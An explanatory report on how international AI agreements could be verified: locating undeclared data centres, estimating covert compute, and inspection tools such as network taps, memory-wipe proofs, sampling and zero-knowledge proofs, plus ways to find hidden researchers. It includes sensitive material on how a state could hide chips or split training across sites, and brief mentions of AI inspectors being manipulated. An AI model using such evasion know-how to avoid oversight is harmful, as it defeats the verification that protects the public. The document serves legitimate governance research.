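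Cooling equipment is more distinctive. The densest AI halls produce so much heat that most need large cooling machines on the roof or around the walls. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of the nonprofit Epoch AI calls cooling a "very useful clue" to a site's power consumption. But some chillers are indoors. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside and can house tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

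Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site in Texas, for example, is running, but they can hardly fly over a foreign military base. Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight, so they show heat only indirectly, through water vapour above a cooling tower or a blur where fans are turning. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, considers a covert Chinese programme underneath a hydroelectric dam, which could provide electricity without using the public grid and water to carry the heat away.

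### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from a photograph of a roof to an estimate of the chips underneath. The analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

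IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × computing overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, and the computing overhead allows for everything in the computing halls besides the AI chips, such as memory and networking.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW.

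Epoch assumes that a company like Google needs at most 1.2 watts in total for every watt of IT power, and that the cooling capacity lies between the IT power and the total power. The computers in Omaha would therefore use between 175 and 210 MW. For Google's servers, Epoch multiplies the power of the chips by 1.74 to include the other equipment. If the computers used 190 MW and each chip used 1,000 watts, a round number chosen for illustration, the building would hold about 109,000 chips.

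The analyst still has to work out which chips the site uses. Epoch usually infers this from the owner and the opening date, because it has separate estimates of which company bought which chips and when. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents. Identifying the chips would be much harder for a covert project, since the analyst wouldn't know who owned the building or what chips the owner had managed to buy.

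Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. According to product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, but the errors have been smaller in practice. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Analysts can use this method to distinguish a hall of 10,000 chips from one of 100,000, but they could not detect an extra 5,000 chips in the larger hall.

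### The case of Horinger

Satellite images can help analysts study a computing site in a country they can't easily visit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs the growth of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, mainly from such images.

| Date | What the images showed | Estimated compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins in three zones | 0 |
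| June 2025 | First AI building complete, with fans turning | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second AI building complete, with fans turning and cars outside | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third AI building complete, with fans turning | 81,000 |

Someone who noticed the land clearing would have had 20 months before the first AI building began operating. But they could not have told from the clearing alone what the buildings were for. One of the three zones never received enough cooling for AI work, and that difference appeared only later.

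By August the site had about 170 MW of IT power, and Epoch projects 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch's report of 6 November, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The comparison is useful evidence of China's position in the race, but it is less reassuring to an authority looking for dangerous projects, because even 81,000 H100-equivalents is near the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

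Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100-equivalent. Scher and Thiergart put the figure for an actual H100 at roughly 1,200 watts. A covert project with smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore do the same work with little more than half the electricity and less cooling.

Horinger wasn't hidden either, so there was public information about it that a covert project would not release. Its construction began with an official ceremony, a local government announced progress on one of its buildings, and Epoch used a published figure for how full the area's server racks were.

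### Why it is so hard to show that nothing is hidden

To show that there are no undeclared data centres, an authority would have to search everywhere one could be and be confident that it had not overlooked or misidentified anything. Confirming that a declared data centre is where its owner says it is can take only one clear photograph.

The map of large computing sites is far from complete, even when nobody is trying to hide them. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, Epoch's coverage had risen to an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. Much of the rest is missing because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch often learns about a site from company announcements or the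 news before it looks for the building.

Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and that together these could hold a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site could power about 83,000 H100s at 1,200 watts each. Epoch is a small organisation that relies on public and commercial sources. A major government could surely find more, but it would be looking for sites whose operators were trying to hide them.

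Epoch calculated the 46 per cent by comparing the sites it had found with an estimate of all the AI chips ever sold. Photographs alone could not have shown that about half the world's compute was missing from its map. An authority could make the same comparison to look for hidden chips, but it would need far better records, because even a 1 per cent error in the total could hide enough chips for a frontier training run.

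*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore sets inspectors the more modest goal of verifying that there are "not many" advanced AI chips at undeclared sites. The acceptable number depends on what people can do with the chips, so it will fall as algorithms improve.

### Why Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips

A covert project can spread its chips across several data centres through *distributed training*, in which the sites work on the same model and exchange their results over a network. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100 chips divided equally among 20 sites. Each site would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW. A government could also use a military power source, such as a reactor designed for a ship.

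Communication between sites makes training slower and more expensive. Scher and Thiergart suppose it might add 30 per cent to the cost, which a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford. They expect distributed training to work well enough for such a government, but say its future success is uncertain.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that buildings are the wrong thing to regulate. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used went to work other than AI. Inspectors checking every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, and some of those places would run a government's secret networks. If the agreement is about AI chips, it is simpler to track the chips, starting from the few factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for new buildings, which they think could work well if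 only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

Dividing a project among many sites gives the authority more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the authority would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance for each site was only 1 per cent, the figure would be 18 per cent. Splitting up therefore helps only if small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Running more sites also takes more guards, electricians and engineers, who might talk.

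Undeclared sites become harder to find over time because the same training run needs less power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, the power needed would fall nearly fivefold each year. A training run that needs 120 MW today would need about 5 MW in two years. A project that could not obtain newer chips would benefit only from the better algorithms, and would still need about 13 MW.

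### How much compute a government could hide

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence under Plan A, in which the two countries agree to put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both can check. It assumes the United States carries out the plan competently and China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The median is near 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

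Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would find the rest. Most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The forecasters expect these methods to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

Recent experience suggests that this would take much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and public allegations account for about 300,000 of them, the other 360,000 were about 1.6 per cent of the world's stock, slightly above the top of the AI Futures Project's range. The comparison is rough because the smuggling took place over at least two years and US intelligence agencies may know of cases that are not public.

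In the scenario that accompanies the plan, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/400 of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. Open projects use roughly half of the world's compute for AI research, which is about 200 times as much as the covert project has. The forecasters calculate that even with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute, a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

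The team acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they think further research could improve the estimate considerably. They believe someone would very probably discover a project of this size, but are less sure without future technology such as reliable lie detectors. They also consider covert projects much more dangerous if the agreement begins after AI has started to accelerate its own development.

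Critics of the plan focus on the amount of hidden compute instead of its share. The median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is about what Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have in 2026, and 15 times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. One critic argues that an H100 may already perform as many operations per second as a human brain, so the hidden chips could run more than a million simulated minds, or fewer minds at many times human speed. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to match a brain. The more practical worry is that a covert project could discover, or rediscover, a method that everyone else had agreed not to use. The forecasters reply that projects with far less compute than the leading ones have rarely made sudden breakthroughs.

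Which side is right depends on what the authority is trying to prevent. If the danger is one country overtaking another, the hidden share of total computing power matters, and the open projects can stay ahead by continuing to grow. If any AI above a certain level is dangerous, the absolute amount of hidden computing power matters, and progress by the open projects offers no protection in itself.

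The choice also affects what the authority should do about new chips. Plan A lets the world's compute keep growing, partly so that a covert project falls further behind. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this adds "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use the extra chips for dangerous work if the agreement collapsed. Stopping chip production would avoid that, and in Gan's model it would keep the time available to catch a cheat from shrinking. But it would make every hidden chip more valuable. The forecasters think that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a real one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry.

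## Checking what declared computers are used for

An authority that knew the location of every large data centre would still have to find out whether the chips inside were serving customers, which an agreement might allow, or training a model that the agreement forbade. Inspectors could tell by reading everything on the machines, but they would then see the model's weights, the company's methods and its customers' private conversations, which few owners would show to a rival.

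Inspectors therefore need evidence that the owner can't fake and that reveals little else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four parts. At a declared site, inspectors have to confirm that the listed computations happened as described, that they obeyed the rules, and that the list is complete. Inspectors also have to search for undeclared sites. A check that works well for one part can be useless for another. For example, re-running a chatbot's answer can confirm which model produced it, but can't show what else the chips were used for.

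### Slowing the links between racks

A large data centre keeps its chips in cabinets called racks, each holding up to about a hundred. During training, the racks work on different data and have to keep combining their corrections to the model's weights. For a large model, one set of corrections can be as big as the model. Inference, such as a chatbot answering users, mostly sends text in and out. If inspectors remove the fast cables between racks and leave slow ones, ordinary training should stall while chatbots keep working.

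*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the fast cables at about 400 gigabytes a second and considers a limit of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack. It bases that limit on Google's traffic in late 2025, when Google processed about 480 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 20 kilobytes a second for a rack of 100. A terabyte of corrections would take two and a half seconds to cross the fast cables, but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second.

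The inspector sees only the cables and a meter reading, so the owner's secrets are safe. The equipment is simple, and according to the same essay, governments could probably install it securely with a year's notice. But a speed limit does not show what the machines are computing. It also rules out services that need a lot of data, such as video. Researchers can already train with much less communication, and according to the essay, a speed limit probably would not slow training much unless inspectors added a stronger check.

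### Proving that the memory is empty

Information can still build up in a rack with a slow link. At 100 kilobytes a second, about 8.6 gigabytes could enter in a day. Inspectors could have the owner regularly wipe the rack's memory and reload an approved model, but they would need proof that the wipe had worked.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the first tests of such a proof. The inspector sends the machine a short random seed. The machine uses the seed to calculate enough numbers to fill its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a tight deadline. If the machine had kept something else in part of its memory, some numbers would be missing and it would have to recalculate them.

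The calculation uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can predict without computing it. Each number is the hash of its own position and several earlier numbers, so replacing a missing one means recomputing a long series of hashes. Amodo arranged the numbers so that replacing any one of them would take at least 65,536 hashes, while in its tests the server's main processor could do only 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply.

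Amodo tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and then measured its speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up from those measurements, it estimates that wiping the working memory of a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take over 24 hours.

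The 24-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation from one drive. Nobody has timed a full wipe, and writing to several drives at once might be quicker. Amodo also corrected its wipe times because the first version of the post left out part of the security requirement.

Some memory stays unwiped because it holds the operating system and the wiping program. On the Raspberry Pi, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes. It hopes to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped on larger machines, but even that may be too much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that inspectors would need to wipe more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, because a gigabyte is enough to hold a small model.

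The same essay calls for a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. A daily wipe of that length would take up 3 per cent of the machines' working time. If a daily wipe took 24 hours, the machines would have no time for work, so Amodo is looking at data centres that keep their disks away from the chips.

### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

Inspectors could also check the computations themselves. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, sets out a draft design for two governments that expect each other to cheat. Cankaya, Barnett and Scher all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

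Glass splitters copy the light in every cable that leaves a group of racks. A simple device called a *network tap* calculates a hash of each chunk of traffic and sends the hash to the inspector. The hash doesn't reveal the traffic, but it stops the owner from changing the record later. The owner keeps the original data. At any time, the inspector can pick hashes at random, and the owner has to deliver the matching data to a sealed room in the same data centre. Computers chosen by the owner, the inspector and a third party each repeat the computation there. Only the verdict leaves the room, and only if all three agree on it.

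An owner who can't produce data that match the hash fails the check. If the data match but the computation gives a different answer, either the owner described the work falsely or something broke, and people have to investigate.

With three sets of computers, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Scher and Thiergart had called a data centre that all parties trust "a tall order". Cankaya thinks both sides would need to agree only on parts that do no computing, such as the glass splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

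Re-running also works only if the same computation gives exactly the same answer twice. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya's paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that an inspector can reproduce the rounding exactly after learning a few facts, including the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and logging it adds almost no overhead. The demonstration used inference on a small model with 4 billion weights. A whole data centre runs far more varied software, and any update could stop the results from matching.

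Training is harder to record than inference. A few hundred chips serving customers can sit inside one monitored group, with only text and files crossing its boundary. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster cables. Baker and colleagues think tapping the connections between servers is possible, but tapping those of individual chips would be very difficult.

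Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the taps but leaves open how to decide whether the recorded work was allowed. Comparing a model with an approved list is easy, but deciding whether a long technical conversation was helping someone build a weapon takes judgement, and there would be far too many conversations for people to read. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors in the sealed room, though he lists making them resistant to manipulation as an unsolved problem.

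### How much a small sample can catch

Inspectors don't need to re-run much. If they check a random fraction *q* of all computations, a single forbidden one escapes with probability 1 − *q*. All of *k* forbidden ones escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

| Forbidden computations (*k*) | Caught if inspectors check 0.1% | Caught if inspectors check 0.01% |
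|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Large violations are the easiest to catch. If a forbidden project needed a billion computations, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it by sampling three in every billion. Sampling is also quick. A 0.1 per cent sample would detect a project running 1,000 forbidden computations a day about once a day on average, whereas satellites and customs records can take months.

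Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 checks find nothing forbidden, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.1 per cent of the work was forbidden, however large the data centre is. In his example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 per cent is 17 million requests. If any AI above a certain level is dangerous, the authority needs to limit the total amount of forbidden work, not just its share. It can do this by checking a fixed fraction of all requests, which requires more checks as the data centre grows.

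The formula holds only if a check always recognises forbidden work. If checks recognised it only half the time, the 95 per cent in the table would fall to 78 per cent. Checks would also raise false alarms. Checking 0.1 per cent of 17 billion daily requests means 17 million checks, and if one in a million failed because of a harmless fault, inspectors would have 17 false alarms a day to investigate. Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame real violations on such faults. He wants both sides to test the system for common errors beforehand and to agree on a procedure that always settles whether an alarm came from error or malice.

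### Work that never enters the records

Sampling can't catch a computation that left no record. For instance, signals might leave the machines by a route the taps don't cover, and Cankaya thinks reducing such leaks to a very small amount is much more realistic than stopping them entirely. Inspectors therefore need a separate way to check that the list of declared work is complete.

One way is *compute accounting*, in which inspectors add up the chip time the declared work should have taken and compare it with what the site could supply. A site with 50,000 chips has 1.2 million chip-hours a day. If the declared work accounts for 95 per cent of them, the other 60,000 equal the output of 2,500 chips running all day. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* treats 95 per cent as the minimum because it assumes a government might be able to hide 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere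 anyway.

Power meters could help show how hard the chips were working. But Baker and colleagues say that modelling how much computation and electricity a job should need is an open problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that compute accounting still requires research and development. The essay on slowing training first called it an open question whether governments could set up any sufficiently strong check at short notice. A more hopeful note, added later, says that accounting for memory and re-running outputs are probably workable and that prototypes of some measures might appear within months.

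*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test for frontier training that would not require a data centre's owner to reveal what its computers were doing. The owner would have to prove that the work was divided into small, separate jobs. Inference divides naturally in this way, but frontier training has to combine what the machines have learned from enormous amounts of data. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass the test while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to get around it.

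### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. The owner of an AI model could prove that a particular answer came from an approved set of weights without showing anyone the weights. The inspector would not need a sealed room or a copy of the data.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how it works. The owner first rewrites the computation as equations in whole numbers and publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which prevents later changes. The inspector then challenges the owner with random numbers. Much of a model's work is very long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets the inspector test a sum without adding it up. Each round of challenges halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. An owner who had changed the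 result would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.

Checking a proof takes a few seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. Xia and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights through a text of 2,048 tokens. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, proving a single step of light retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

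AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. A proof also has to cover every intermediate result. For one retraining step on a model of 7 billion weights, the intermediate results take up about 2.9 terabytes, roughly 200 times the size of the model. A single GPU can handle them only because the program processes one layer at a time.

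Proving every request would take an impractical amount of computation, but sampling helps here too. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of his example fleet, could produce enough proofs to show with 95 per cent confidence that less than 0.028 per cent of a day's requests broke the rules. Extrapolating from much smaller models, he expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to take ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require 1,000 GPUs. A limit of 0.028 per cent would still allow nearly 5 million of the 17 billion daily requests to break the rules.

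The computation needed for proofs may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues mention a company, Attestable, that claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times the rate of the 13-billion-weight system, though on a newer chip. The claim comes from the company's blog, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which the owner commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals only a few randomly chosen entries.

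Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs could cover frontier training as well. For companies to accept this, the proofs would probably have to add only a few per cent to the cost of a training run, far less than a thousandfold. Most current systems hide a model's weights but not its overall structure, which a company may also want to keep secret. Because the proofs use whole numbers, they don't exactly reproduce the rounding on real AI chips, so Cankaya keeps them as a backup plan until they improve.

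### Six layers and when they might be ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, and they think any one of them, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence gathering. Even mediocre layers would be useful together, since three independent ones that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven in eight. But the taps and the sensors both depend on inspectors being able to guard the equipment, so a failure to guard it could weaken both.

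Some chips already on sale have built-in security features that let them produce a signed statement of which program they ran. *Beyond Training* estimates that AI companies could adapt these chips to cover inference within two or three years if a regulator insisted. That might satisfy a government regulating its own companies, but a rival government would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues warn that owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

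The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover smaller ones.

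*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that the stronger versions of its measures would take about a year to put in place. Developers might then need at least another year to find workarounds, giving governments time to build something more robust. The paper gives no such estimate for an agreement that begins once AI is already speeding up research, because AI could then help developers find workarounds much sooner.

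## Small projects and the watching of whole populations

A project too small for Baker and colleagues' checks could run in a rented office that is on no list of declared sites and has no rooftop equipment for satellites to photograph. The harm it could do depends on how capable an AI its owners can get from a few chips, and that capability increases every year. If the machines become too small to find, the authority has to look for the people who use them and decide how many people to watch.

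### How fast the necessary compute is shrinking

Barnett's range for algorithmic progress is wide, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, partly because the studies behind it measured different things.

The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results from language models of 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors between 5.3 and 1.8 a year. The estimate covers *pre-training*, in which a model first learns to predict text, but not *post-training*, which makes the model useful or teaches it to reason.

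*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two other estimates close to this one. A study of freely downloadable models, which accounted for falling hardware prices, estimated progress at about 3-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested about 4-fold in 2025, though he called it a guess.

A newer estimate is 6-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

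capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Each family used a single training recipe, so the differences within it came from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

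However, the three families separately gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. If extra compute helps less than expected, better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the family that gave 20, but found no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median of the lines gives 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold. For the following year, the author expected about 20-fold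 progress, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Catch-up progress is the most relevant measure for a small covert project, which may only need to repeat what a large company has already done. But the measure may overstate the gains of newer models, because some developers train their models to do well on the tests and some models reason for longer before they answer. A project that relied on long reasoning would need fewer chips for training but more to run the model.

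| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after three years, starting from 100,000 | Their electricity use | Time until eight chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3,700 | 4.4 MW | 8.6 years |
| 6-fold | 460 | 560 kW | 5.3 years |
| 16-fold | 24 | 29 kW | 3.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1 | 1.2 kW | 2.3 years |

The figures in the table are all for the same type of chip, at 1,200 watts each, and the same length of training run. After three years at the slowest rate, the project would still need a small data centre. At the 6-fold rate, its chips would fit in five racks. At the 16-fold rate, they would fit in three ordinary AI servers and draw about as much power as two dozen American homes. A group could use half as many chips by training for twice as long.

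Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. But it warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data, which may make "algorithmic progress" the wrong name. If so, a small group could gain a lot by copying a good dataset, without hiring anyone who can invent algorithms.

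### Improvements that pay off at large scale

Extrapolating directly from 100,000 chips to 24 assumes that better methods help small projects as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to account for a well-known estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. The components they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another 10-fold gain. The total gain at small scale was therefore under 100-fold, which over 11 years is at most about 1.5-fold a year.

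Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as projects grow. The larger was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which most current language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The trend implies 77 times less at the scale of leading models in 2017. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the better balance for 3.7, which together make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

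They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. Measured progress may also have depended on compute budgets growing every year. If so, an authority that stopped large training runs might also slow the fall in compute requirements, and the table above would be too pessimistic.

This gives an authority only limited reassurance. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, while leading models have many billions, so the results for large models are extrapolations. A covert project could also run far larger experiments than these. Their trend lines start at 10^16 operations, and a single server with eight H100s can reach about 10^21 over a research project. A few dozen modern chips may provide much of the benefit that Gundlach and colleagues associate with scale. The transformer is also public, so a small project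 can use it without repeating the expensive work that showed its value.

### Research on eight chips

A small group could also use its chips to invent new methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) worries that an agreement limiting only compute would leave people free to keep reducing the compute they needed. He therefore considers how governments could enforce a ban on some kinds of AI research, without settling which kinds they should ban.

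Scher cites a study by Barnett of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Few individuals own that much computing power, but any university department or small company could. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he did not set out to look for one.

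Many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so researchers have to test the promising ones on larger machines, which helps the authority. A group that had secretly found a better method would also want to use it on the largest machines available, which inspectors would be monitoring under an agreement. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored machines and look for methods that were unknown before the ban. This would not stop a group from using its method in a secret data centre. It is also not known outside the leading companies how much a shortage of chips holds back their research.

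People with the right skills are scarcer than chips. Scher estimates that there are thousands of them if only the technical staff of leading AI companies count, and tens of millions if every software engineer does. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. He also guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If 30,000 people worked in the field before the ban, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000. Scher calls this guess speculative, and it depends on people believing that the authority will enforce the ban.

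### Finding the people involved

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. Eight are for finding or discouraging covert projects, and he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find the most.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips and pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone inside a secret government laboratory would probably need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. An AI authority would also need its own fund for rewards, because a government that ran a covert project would be unlikely to pay a fine.

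Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. Suppose each person who knew about a project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people and just under 10 per cent with ten. Loyalty and fear would make the real figures lower in some countries, and small groups of true believers might never produce a report.

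Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants, and search financial records for chip rentals or unusual hiring without waiting for someone to come forward. Some offenders would give themselves away by publishing results or organising meetings, especially if they thought the ban was wrong. Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres are easy to see and the research needs few of them.

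Inspectors could also interview researchers about their work since the ban began, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent mistreatment. An honest engineer might mention a colleague who had left for a job nobody could describe. Scher would add lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look, but an authority interviewing thousands of people would then have many of them to investigate further.

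Search warrants could then provide stronger evidence. Research is hard to do without notes, so searching a suspect's computers and files may turn up records of forbidden experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches so that local officials had less chance to warn the suspect. Undercover officers could also pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers looking for unregistered chips, to catch people willing to take part.

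Scher proposes that an AI read all of a declared AI company's software, experiment logs and research documents, and report only whether they contain forbidden research. Human inspectors would see the company's secrets only if they had to investigate a finding. But they would need to know that the AI had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it. A researcher could also keep forbidden research on a laptop at home, so Scher considers installing monitoring software on work devices and requiring secure offices where staff can't bring personal ones.

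If tests show that a company's finished models have improved when neither its compute nor its approved methods have changed, someone may be doing forbidden research. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data. It detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions. When the pace had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. The researchers recommend combining such a test with other evidence.

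### When AI does the research

All of these measures depend on covert projects needing people. According to METR's November findings, Anthropic's AI still mostly assisted human researchers. If AI takes over the work completely, a covert project will need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff. AI researchers would not expose the project by moving their families to safety or gossiping with former colleagues, as human staff might. The staff of ten in the earlier example might fall to two, with only a 2 per cent chance that either would make a report in a year.

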